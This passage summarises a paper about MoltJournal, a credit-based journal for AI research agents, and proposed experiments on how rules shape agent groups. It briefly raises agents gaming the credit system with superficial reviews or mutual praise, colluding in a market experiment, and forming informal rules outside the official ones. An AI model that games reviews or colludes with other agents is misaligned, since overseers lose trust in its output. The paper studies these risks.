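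Törnberg applies these ideas to MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that do research. Operators earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews and spend them when their agents submit papers, so an operator can't submit many papers without doing its share of the reviewing. The journal assesses the soundness and importance of findings separately and keeps a public record of its decisions. Törnberg designed and runs the journal, and the paper reports no results from it. Operators might respond to the credits by having their agents write many superficial reviews or praise one another's work.

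The paper proposes experiments in which researchers would give several groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. They would measure what each group achieved separately from whether it stayed within the limits people had set, since a rule that makes agents more productive could also make them better at something forbidden. The closest existing test is the Cournot market experiment, in which enforced penalties reduced collusion, but it involved only two firms at a time and measured one kind of misconduct. A group of several hundred agents might also develop informal rules, as the agents in OpenAI's test did, so researchers would have to watch for those as well as check whether the agents followed the official ones.
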